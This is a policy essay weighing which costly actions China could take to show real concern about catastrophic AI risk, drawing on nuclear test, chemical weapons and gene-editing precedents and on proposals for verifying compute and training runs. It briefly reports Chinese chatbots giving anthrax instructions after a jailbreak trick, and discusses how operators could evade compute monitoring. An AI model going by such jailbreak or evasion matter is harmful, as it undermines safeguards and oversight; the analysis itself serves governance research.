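# Costly actions China could take to show concern about catastrophic AI risk

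## What would make an action by Beijing count as evidence of concern

China and the United States build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that such systems cause mass harm, either through misuse, such as in a biological or cyber attack, or through loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or shut them down. Chinese officials have spoken publicly about this risk since at least 2023, and President Xi Jinping did so in July 2026. Analysts outside China disagree about whether the leadership is sincere.

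Beijing gives up little by making speeches about AI risk, but it could also take steps that require more sacrifice: open its data centres to foreign inspectors, keep its strongest models from public download, make safety tests a legal condition of release, disclose how its armed forces use AI and what has gone wrong, spend heavily on safety research, or slow its own development without waiting for Washington. Outsiders could learn a good deal from some of these steps but almost nothing from others, because Beijing has reasons to take those whatever it thinks of the danger.

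What counts as evidence of concern matters because other governments decide what to do partly by what they think Beijing believes. *How China Thinks About AI*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), describes an argument he often hears in conversations about AI safety. It holds that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The conclusion depends on the claim about China, and Thompson notes that many of the people who rely on it begin by admitting that they are not experts on the country. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects leaders in either country who know nothing about the other's safeguards to assume that it has abandoned safety to win the race. Yet in the same paper, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for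 the United States and China* (2026), he also warns that American officials can't take Chinese assurances at their word. If Washington misjudges Beijing, it could reject a partner that wanted a deal, or give up part of its lead to one that never intended to keep the deal.

Sheehan (2024) judged in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities, though it remained entangled with geopolitical competition. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) reported that some influential members of China's AI policy community had voiced growing worry about frontier risks and an interest in slowing development, even as official spokesmen dismissed American calls for a slowdown. This is evidence of concern among advisers and experts, but it is harder to say how much of that concern reaches the top leadership.

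Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, sees China's AI safety efforts as positioning. In late 2025, Colville pointed out that the government's 2017 AI plan named higher international status as the main benefit of AI, ahead of security and growth. Colville also quoted an expert commentary published with a safety framework from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of public AI services, which said the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. Finally, Colville cited a test in which two Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3-Max, gave instructions for making anthrax after a simple, well-known trick. The chatbot test is the weakest evidence of motive, since a government can worry about a risk and still regulate it badly. The commentary is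 stronger evidence, but a framework may attract customers and lower risk at the same time.

Official statements have become fairly strong. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also encouraged open source, objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and promised training and technology to developing countries. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, gathers earlier statements. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must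 be able to press the stop button at critical moments. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that reckless competition among countries would bring on a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that everyone ignores. The starkest language came in November 2026 from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), by the blogger jacquesthibs, reported that the journal carried a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* piece did not call for slowing down.

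Specialists who read Xi's speech could not determine the motive from the text. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of short commentaries, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin noted that "controllability" is an old term in Chinese AI policy. It may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. But she knew of no earlier occasion when Xi had used "loss of control" specifically about AI. Even so, she found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about the same failures as the international AI safety community.

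Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, pointed out in the same forum that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant matter while Chinese models lagged. Now that the models are near the frontier, China has more reason to show foreign audiences and customers that it shares their concerns. It also has more to fear from the models themselves. A worried leadership and an ambitious one would therefore have changed their tone at about the same time, so the change is poor evidence of either worry or ambition. From the Chinese side, Dong complains in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, that when the same words are used to describe a real risk and to shut out a competitor, it is hard to tell one purpose from the other.

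### The cost and what comes back

A government worried about catastrophic AI risk would give up something of value to lower it, while one that talks about the risk to gain status, influence or advantage would give up little. Real leaderships have a mix of these motives, and China's includes people who disagree with one another, but comparing the two pure cases is enough to identify actions that could distinguish concern from positioning.

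Suppose either government can take an action at a cost *c*. The action brings a diplomatic gain *b*, such as goodwill or influence. It may also bring side benefits *k* unrelated to lowering catastrophic risk, such as protecting technology from foreign copying or constraining a rival. The worried government also places a value *r* on the lower risk. For the positioning government, that value is close to zero and is treated as zero here.

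The positioning government acts if *b* + *k* is greater than *c*. The worried government acts if *b* + *k* + *r* is greater than *c*. The action therefore separates them only when

*b* + *k* < *c* < *b* + *k* + *r*.

Suppose an action by Beijing would bring a diplomatic gain worth 2 units and a reduction in risk worth 5. If the action costs between 2 and 7 units, a government that wanted only the diplomatic gain would not take it, but one that also valued the lower risk would. An action in that range is a costly signal, and taking it gives observers some evidence of Beijing's motives.

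| Cost *c* | Side benefits *k* | Net gain, positioning government | Net gain, worried government | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −2 | +3 | Only the worried one |
| 4 | 3 | +1 | +6 | Both |
| 8 | 0 | −6 | −1 | Neither |

The top two rows have the same cost, but with side benefits of 3, an action that had distinguished the two governments perfectly no longer distinguishes them at all. Cost alone is therefore a poor guide to whether Beijing is concerned, and an observer also has to consider what Beijing gains from the action. Arcesati had this problem with press reports that China might restrict foreign access to its open models. She could not tell whether the discussion came from fear of dangerous systems or from fear that know-how would leak abroad. She could roughly estimate the cost, *c*, but had no good estimate of the side benefits, *k*.

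In the bottom row, where the action has a cost of 8, the worried government also declines to act, so an observer would be wrong to take its refusal for indifference.

The diplomatic gain, *b*, also depends on the audience. If Washington declared some safety measure to be proof of good faith and offered to relax its chip export controls in return, *b* might rise from 2 to 5. With a cost of 4 and no side benefits, the positioning government would then take the measure too, so the measure would no longer be good evidence of concern. Sheehan argues against trading export controls for safety promises because half-hearted concessions produce bad safety work. A second reason to oppose such trades is that a reward large enough to induce the action also removes most of its value as evidence.

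### Paying now and paying later

The costs discussed so far are incurred at the time of the action, but costs often come later. *Decoding Intentions*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. The report distinguishes four mechanisms by when and how the sender incurs the cost.

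The government incurs sunk costs at the start and cannot recover them, whatever it does later. CSET's examples include licensing rules for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities. Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a policy statement or a vote in an international body, that would be embarrassing or worse to break. Installment costs are spread over time. Lasting verification, in which an outside party checks that a state or company keeps to a limit, would impose them. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can offset them later. CSET counts investment in more interpretable AI models, whose workings people can follow, as a reducible cost. If the sender expects to recover a cost, the signal is weaker than the initial cost suggests, for the same reason that side benefits weaken a signal.

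In judging Beijing's actions, the main distinction is between costs it bears immediately and costs it bears only if it breaks a promise and is caught. Suppose a promise would cost 4 to keep, signing it brings a diplomatic gain of 2 and no side benefits, and a government caught cheating loses 10. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, cheating has an expected cost of only 1, so the positioning government gains by signing and then cheating. The worried government signs too, so the signature is worthless as evidence. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 50 percent, the expected cost of cheating rises to 5. Cheating and complying then both cost more than the gain of 2, so the positioning government doesn't sign, while the worried one still finds the agreement worthwhile.

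Xi's agreement with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons is weak evidence of concern. No outsider checks what software runs in a Chinese command post, and a government with no interest in catastrophic AI risk would probably still prefer to keep launch decisions for itself. Proposals can be even weaker evidence, because a government that expects others to reject a strict rule gives up almost nothing by offering it. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, a commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, recalls that China and Russia drafted a treaty against weapons in outer space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but won little support for it.

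Sheehan describes another kind of evidence, which the four quantities do not capture well. If Chinese officials say that they take a risk seriously and test for it, he argues, a long technical conversation will often show whether they have put real thought into it. This helps distinguish a worried government from one that is positioning, because officials who have done the work can answer detailed questions easily, while officials who haven't would have to do much of it in order to bluff. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue on AI. That dialogue could give American officials a chance to have such conversations. They would learn a limited amount, though, because Sheehan himself says that such talks build confidence in the other side's understanding rather than its intentions, and that understanding does not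 guarantee action.

### How far an observer should move

Few actions perfectly distinguish a worried government from a positioning one, but some are stronger evidence than others. An action's likelihood ratio measures this strength. It is the probability that a worried government would take the action, divided by the probability that a positioning government would. A ratio of 1 means the action is no evidence either way. The further the ratio is above 1, the more an observer should raise their estimate of the probability that the concern is real.

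Suppose, for illustration, that an observer starts out 30 percent confident that Beijing is worried. The odds are then 30 to 70, or about 0.43, and the observer multiplies them by the likelihood ratio.

- Some action is 90 percent likely from a worried government and 60 percent likely from a positioning one, a ratio of 1.5. The odds rise to 0.64, which is a probability of 39 percent.
- Some other action is 75 percent likely from a worried government and 10 percent likely from a positioning one, a ratio of 7.5. The odds rise to 3.2, which is a probability of 76 percent.

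These percentages are judgements, since there is no sample of worried governments to count them from, and two sensible people may give noticeably different figures. The exercise is useful because it requires an estimate of the second number, which is how often a government that didn't care about safety would have taken the same action. Admirers of a Chinese initiative tend to leave this out and explain only why a government that did care would take it.

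The same calculation applies when an action doesn't happen. If the observer expected it with 75 percent probability from a worried government and 10 percent from a positioning one, its absence should lower the probability that the government is worried from 30 percent to about 11. If the two probabilities were instead 30 percent and 4 percent, the ratio would still be 7.5, but the action's absence would lower the 30 percent only to about 24, because most worried governments would have held back as well. Very demanding actions fit this second case, so their absence is not very informative even though taking them would be strong evidence of concern.

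An observer who gave each of six statements in the MIRI memo a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and treated them as independent, would raise the probability that Beijing is concerned from 30 percent to 83 percent on speeches alone. But the statements are not independent, because a government that is only positioning itself will also have its ambassador repeat the chosen message in New York, its vice premier in Davos and its president in Shanghai. After the first statement, the rest deserve ratios much nearer to 1, unless one of them adds something new or requires the speaker to give something up. Xi's reference to loss of control and the *Qiushi* warning are both somewhat new, but neither has yet required Beijing to give up anything that an outsider can see.

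### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The day before Xi's speech, China took a concrete step by helping to found an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and others joined China at the signing on 16 July in Shanghai, where WAICO has its headquarters. WAICO's stated aim is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first of them to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

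Founding an international AI body is weak evidence of concern, because a government seeking influence would do it too, probably with more enthusiasm. A worried government might well found one. If AI risks cross borders, someone has to convene the affected countries, and a founder can hope to add stricter rules later.

Founding the AI cooperation organization offered China prestige and a chance to shape AI governance, and both gains belong to *b*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, makes the prestige clear in its headline and quotes Kazakhstan's president praising China's leadership. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that visiting leaders commended China's contributions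 to AI governance. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), China Economic Review's summary of reporting by the magazine Caixin, called the project a push to shape governance outside the United Nations system.

The side benefits may be larger. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, wrote in the DigiChina forum that WAICO is a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries onto Chinese AI technology. Governments that train their officials on Chinese systems may later buy them. The Strategist's commentary likewise called Beijing's efforts "largely self-serving". Schaefer added that China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies had seldom done well, so China may not see these gains.

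The costs to China are modest by comparison: hosting a headquarters and making some diplomatic effort. Xi's accompanying pledges to developing countries included 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, application centres with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Such aid would make sense even for a government unaware of the risk of losing control of AI.

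Someone might put the chance of founding WAICO at 95 percent for a worried government and 90 percent for a positioning one. The ratio is then about 1.06, so an observer who saw a 30 percent chance that Beijing was worried would raise it to about 31 percent. Few plausible figures would change that result much while founding WAICO requires so little sacrifice. The founding agreement's aims, as reported by Xinhua, include no limit on what members may build. If China accepted such a limit on its own strongest systems through WAICO and let other members check compliance, it would give up something that a positioning government wants to keep.

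## Earlier cases: nuclear testing, chemical weapons and gene editing

China has accepted limits on dangerous technology before, and at least one of them required a large sacrifice. In 1996 it stopped testing nuclear weapons and signed a treaty banning the tests. In 1997 it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened its chemical plants to foreign inspectors. After a Chinese scientist announced the world's first gene-edited babies in 2018, a court jailed him and the legislature made the procedure a crime. There are years of later behaviour to examine for all three decisions, so it is easier to judge what China gave up and gained than it is with AI.

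### The end of nuclear testing

China announced on 29 July 1996 that it would stop nuclear testing from the next day, according to a July 2026 Hindi-language report by the state broadcaster China Radio International (CRI). On 24 September 1996, China became the second country to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits nuclear explosions of any size.

The halt left China with far less test data than its rivals. The United States conducted 1,054 tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China 45, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) by SWP, a foreign policy institute in Berlin. China's engineers had also recorded their tests with poorer instruments. The gap matters because weapons laboratories now rely on computer simulations calibrated with measurements from old explosions. The treaty still permits "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining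 chain reaction. The United States has carried out 34 of these since 1992 and spends between $10 billion and $16 billion a year on the science that replaces testing.

SWP reports that experts broadly agree China would gain the most if the major powers all resumed testing. If so, China gives up more than the others under the ban. In CSET's terms this is an installment cost, since China forgoes new test data for as long as it complies.

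The treaty also benefited China. Sha Zukang, its chief negotiator, said in Heilmann's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016) that the treaty had halted the race among the five recognised nuclear powers to improve their weapons and made other countries think twice about building their own. Proliferation, he said, was in nobody's interest, and "certainly not a nuclear-weapon state's". These are side benefits (*k* in the notation used earlier), because even a government with no particular fear of nuclear catastrophe would like its rivals to stop improving their warheads and its neighbours to have none. China pressed this point in the talks. According to CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford summary of a report by the Chinese arms control specialist Zou Yunhua, Beijing insisted that the treaty take full effect only when every state able to test, including India, had joined.

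### Image or interest

The best-known account of why China accepted such limits is the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston's article "Learning Versus Adaptation", published in early 1996. Johnston asked whether Chinese leaders had changed their basic beliefs about security or only their tactics, and he found more evidence of changed tactics. China joined arms control bodies partly to look responsible, and for a long time it preferred agreements that restricted others more than itself.

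The test ban was harder to explain in that way because it did restrict China. In *Social States*, Johnston (2007) described three processes that can lead governments to cooperate against their material power interests. In mimicking, newcomers to an institution copy the others because they don't yet know how else to behave. In persuasion, officials come to believe the arguments they hear. In social influence, which he applied to the test ban, a government cooperates because it wants approval and fears being singled out for refusing, even if its beliefs haven't changed.

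A refusal to sign would certainly have been conspicuous. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the UN General Assembly approved the treaty text by 158 votes to 3. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it. Zou's account also fits Johnston's. CISAC lists a wish "to meet the trend of the modern world" among China's reasons for signing, and says that Beijing announced the moratorium partly to show that it was adapting to a trend towards cooperation.

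Sha's recollections of a related decision are more vivid. In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for a fixed period. Sha told Heilmann that Beijing had switched at the last minute to supporting an extension of only 25 years, and that he talked his superiors out of it. He argued that many developing countries had already sponsored the indefinite extension and that it would be "politically wrong" to go against them, which he called a very powerful argument. But he also gave a security reason, that a 25-year limit would invite other states to prepare weapons for the day it ran out. He doesn't say which argument did more to persuade his superiors.

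The rival explanation is that China stopped testing when it had what it needed. Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*, notes that China went on testing once or twice a year throughout the negotiations, when the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped. If disapproval was enough to make Beijing give up testing, it is odd that China kept testing through three years of it. CISAC's summary also says that China had by then established "an effective nuclear force for self-defense", and that it wanted a peaceful environment for economic growth. An opinion article in The Japan Times, *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), cites a New York Times story that the US defence secretary, William Perry, had offered China technology for simulating tests by computer if it signed the treaty. This report is second-hand, and the article does not establish that China received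 anything.

The two explanations are compatible to some extent. China had promised in October 1993 to help conclude a treaty "no later than 1996", so its weapons designers knew their deadline and could fit in their remaining tests. Military need would then explain why China stopped in July 1996 rather than in 1993, and pressure would explain why it stopped after so few tests. A Chinese negotiator of the treaty, writing in China Daily (2014), recalled that the United States had "exerted great pressure upon China". The designers probably wanted more than 45 tests, since experts now expect China to benefit most from a return to testing.

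Fear of the hazard itself plays little part in any of these explanations. Suppose that halting the tests cost China 6 units, while approval abroad was worth 4 and the restraint on other countries was worth 3. Together those benefits exceed the cost, so China would have signed even if it put no value on a lower risk of nuclear catastrophe. An outsider who saw only the cost of 6 could easily have taken the signature as proof of alarm, but a government can also bear a real cost for the sake of status. If Johnston is right, the diplomatic gain *b* is also larger for China than an outsider would guess from the rewards on offer, since approval counted for a lot in 1996 even though other countries gave up nothing to provide it. If an observer put the chance of signing at 80 percent for a government that feared nuclear war and 60 percent for one that cared mainly about its standing, the likelihood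 ratio would be 1.3.

Approval of the moratorium has also lasted. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026), published for the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary, describes it as combining "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

### What outsiders could check

The treaty has never entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named states with nuclear capabilities, and only 35 have ratified. China and the United States have both signed without ratifying, the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Chinese delegates have said for years that work towards ratification is under way. SLDinfo's *CTBT Holdouts* points out that China's legislature normally approves the security laws put before it, so the delay must be the leadership's choice, and suggests, plausibly, that Beijing may be waiting for Washington. With eight other states missing,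 Chinese ratification alone would not bring the treaty into force or let any inspectors in. It would earn some goodwill with little immediate sacrifice, but Beijing would give up a bargaining chip and some of its freedom to resume testing if the United States did.

Without a treaty in force there are no on-site inspections, so outsiders have to rely on instruments. A worldwide network of stations monitors the ground, sea and air for signs of explosions, including radioactive particles. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, says it can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more. China could hardly have hidden a large test, but it might have been able to hide a small one.

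In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno of the US State Department accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and muffling it by "decoupling", or setting it off in a large underground cavity (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). Speaking in Geneva, he also said that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing, which President Donald Trump had said in October 2025 he would resume.

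The public evidence consists of two very small tremors, 12 seconds apart. The State Department estimates the yield at 10 tons. SWP assumes that a cavity muffled the explosion (decoupling), so it multiplies this figure by 20 to 40, gets 200 to 400 tons, and reasons that a blast of that size was probably nuclear. Without a cavity, the estimate stays at 10 tons and this argument fails. SWP's evidence for a cavity is that the second tremor could have been its collapse. SWP also considers the signal unlike a natural earthquake. The Norwegian seismologists whom Liang cites are less sure. They say that earthquakes can produce similar patterns when only one good station has recorded them, and that they can neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

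Tests small enough to escape detection can still have military value. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang also cites, explosions under 100 tons can be used for safety tests and for simple low-yield devices, and those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help to improve warhead designs. A government that had stopped testing for the sake of its image would have strong reason to avoid tests that others could detect, but much less reason to avoid smaller ones. The American charge, if true, fits that pattern. But the charge is unproven, and even a government that sincerely feared nuclear war might have run a small test to check that its warheads could not go off by accident.

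### Inspectors in the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention let outsiders check compliance much more thoroughly. China signed it in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997, days before it took effect. The convention bans chemical weapons completely and requires each member to declare any stocks, any factory that has made the weapons since 1946, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set quantities. Inspectors from the treaty's body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), then visit sites to check the declarations.

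China declared that it had once run a small chemical weapons programme and had no stocks left. Inspectors confirmed that the former production sites were out of action. Since then they have made several hundred visits to Chinese sites, mostly ordinary chemical plants, where they read production records, inspect equipment and may take samples. They also visit the sites where Japan and China are digging up and destroying chemical shells that the Japanese army left behind in 1945.

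Giving up chemical weapons was a modest military sacrifice for China, because a country with nuclear weapons has little need of nerve gas to deter an attack. Russia gave up roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States roughly 28,000, much more than China had to destroy. In nuclear testing, by contrast, China had stopped while far behind its rivals. The main burdens on China were paperwork, the risk to commercial secrets, and the presence of foreign officials with a right to ask questions.

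Joining the convention brought China unusually concrete side benefits. The convention makes a state that abandoned chemical weapons on another state's territory responsible for destroying them, which gave China a legal claim on Japan. China still presses that claim. According to a July 2026 CRI headline, the foreign ministry called the complete destruction of the weapons Japan's inescapable historical, political and legal responsibility. Members also had to stop trading some of the listed chemicals with non-members from 2000, so China would have lost export business if it had stayed out. A government indifferent to the danger of chemical warfare would very probably have joined for these benefits, so membership is weak evidence that China feared chemical warfare.

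The checks have limits. Any member may demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No member has ever demanded one. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and restrict which rooms the inspectors enter, provided it makes a reasonable effort to answer the concern in some other way. The US State Department has said in recent compliance reports that it cannot certify China's compliance, because of research on toxins and drug-based agents that might have military uses. Routine visits can't settle that question because they go to sites the host has declared.

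### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had altered as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Scientists abroad condemned him, as did more than a hundred Chinese scientists in an open letter. Within two months provincial investigators reported that He had forged ethics papers and pursued personal fame. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, and gave two collaborators lighter sentences.

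The charge was practising medicine without a licence. Chinese health rules had forbidden implanting edited embryos since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. The legislature then amended the criminal law. Since March 2021, anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo has faced up to three years in prison in serious cases, and up to seven in the worst. The Party and the State Council issued general guidance on research ethics in 2022. The following year, the science ministry and other agencies introduced a system of ethics reviews, with an extra round of expert review for listed high-risk work, including some AI systems. Guidelines from 2024 rule out any clinical use of edited human embryos for now.

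He Jiankui and his collaborators lost more than the state did. The state gave up a form of medicine that hardly any country permits and that had no military use or industry behind it. Chinese laboratories could still edit embryos, as long as nobody implanted them. If other countries accept the treatment, the ban will start to put China at a disadvantage, but the legislature can repeal it before then. In return, Beijing repaired some of the damage to the reputation of Chinese science and gained more control over its researchers.

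A government would have punished He and tightened the law whether it was alarmed by heritable gene editing or only embarrassed. The timing suggests that embarrassment was at least part of the motive, since the rule had carried no penalty for 15 years until the scandal drew international press coverage. Foreigners can read the law but have to take its enforcement largely on trust. The court closed the trial to the public, citing privacy, and the authorities have not disclosed the children's identities or let foreign scientists examine their health, though there are good reasons to protect the children.

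### When China let inspectors in

Of the three cases, only the Chemical Weapons Convention brought foreign inspectors into China regularly. It applied the same rules to every member, including the United States and Russia. The inspectors came from an international body on whose council China sits, not from a rival government. If China had stayed out, it would have lost trade and its claim on Japan.

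Control of inspections had become a sore point by then. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before a search in a Saudi port found none. CISAC reports that possible abuse of on-site inspections was one of the two issues on which China held firm in the test ban talks. Under the final text, which reverses the chemical convention's procedure, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members vote for it. China did accept monitoring stations on its soil, 12 by Sha's count, but these detect explosions from a distance and don't require anyone to enter a weapons site.

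China has become less suspicious of inspectors where they brought something useful. Sha told Heilmann that China at first saw the International Atomic Energy Agency as a "watchdog" for the interests of developed countries. China joined in the 1980s, when it was about to build a nuclear industry and wanted help meeting technical standards. Sha says its attitude has since changed completely. China also chooses which of its civilian facilities the agency may inspect, because it is a recognised nuclear power.

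China has been less willing to open its military sites. SWP notes that China, like Russia, turned down the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the American test site in Nevada. Accepting might have led to a request to see Lop Nur, the test site in China's north-west, in return. *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), mentions that in March 2026 China showed diplomats from nearly 20 countries around a nuclear plant in Chongqing that had long been out of use.

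CNN reported in October 2026 that American and Chinese officials were discussing visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, and perhaps to their test sites. China raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The talks are informal, and 观察者网 says they are meant to build trust and are separate from the three-way disarmament negotiations that Trump wants and Beijing rejects. Even so, a visit to Lop Nur would be more than China has offered before.

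Negotiators could try to build equal rules, a neutral inspectorate and penalties for staying out into an agreement on AI. Military secrecy would be a harder problem. OPCW inspectors look for a weapon that China says it has given up, so if its declaration is honest, it has few military secrets to protect from them. Inspectors in a data centre would be looking at a technology that China is still racing to improve.

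## Accepting inspection of computing power and training runs

Most proposals for inspecting a country's AI industry start with computing power, or compute. In a training run for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The weights fit on a few disks, but the chips fill large buildings, and very few factories can make them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for governing compute rather than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect it, governments can deny access to it, and engineers can measure it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

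Much of the later work builds on Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that software on each chip save occasional snapshots of the model's weights during training, along with a hash of each snapshot, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Developers would keep a transcript of every large training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that their snapshots matched a declared transcript. A register would track chips from the factory onward so that every chip stayed in the pool inspectors draw from.

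*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features built into chips, taps on the network cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Once fully developed, any one of these could in principle verify an agreement by itself, so a state would have to evade all six to cheat undetected. Full development is some way off. The methods that depend on people could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work, and a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until research improves them.

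### How the checks would work

Inspectors would first need to know how many chips exist and where they are. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that having so few suppliers makes it feasible to track each new chip from the factory to its data centre. Ansari rates both a chip register and software that checks a chip's location as engineering jobs that need no new science. To check the location, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond must be within about 150 kilometres of the server.

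A register of chips kept at TSMC would not cover those that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, produces for Huawei and others. China would therefore have to let inspectors into its chip factories as well as its data centres. Chips already in the country would be registered only if their owners declared them or inspectors found them.

The next task is to find out what the known clusters are doing. Inspectors could already visit data centres, but visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Electricity meters can already show how hard a site is running, but they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that classifies workloads from power, network and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperated, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

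A counter on the chip itself would be harder to fool. Nvidia's H100, a widely used American AI chip, already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counter for debugging, and an owner who controls the chip's firmware could tamper with it. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to spread. If work began now, secure counters would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

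China and the United States would also each have reason to distrust a monitoring circuit designed in the other country. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by moving the monitoring outside the chips. The proposed device would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and compute a hash of everything that passes through them. The inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they could pick some and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to them. Optical splitters would let the operator confirm that the inspectors received only hashes.

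Cankaya and colleagues have published a design for a device meant to stop an operator from sending out the results of a secret training run. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would not directly stop the run, and somebody would still have to guard the building against a hidden cable.

To test whether a declared run matches its records, inspectors would repeat parts of it. They would start from the weights saved at one point, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next saved weights. They would need to repeat only a small sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks would catch the operator 96 percent of the time, however many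 records there are.

Checking a training run by repeating part of it is still a research problem. AI chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so inspectors must tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide something within that tolerance. A developer might also design code and data to pass the partial check. The two governments would need a shared computer cluster that both trusted and that neither could use to steal the other's models.

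These measures apply only to sites that inspectors know about, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the most likely point of failure for verification. They find that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for some 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. The evidence for that limit is thin. In one open study, a classifier found every site above 10 MW, but the study included only four smaller sites, and the classifier missed them all. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling units as a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an owner trying to conceal a site could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

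Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming a company. Many of these may be in ordinary commercial data centres, but some could be used in a hidden cluster.

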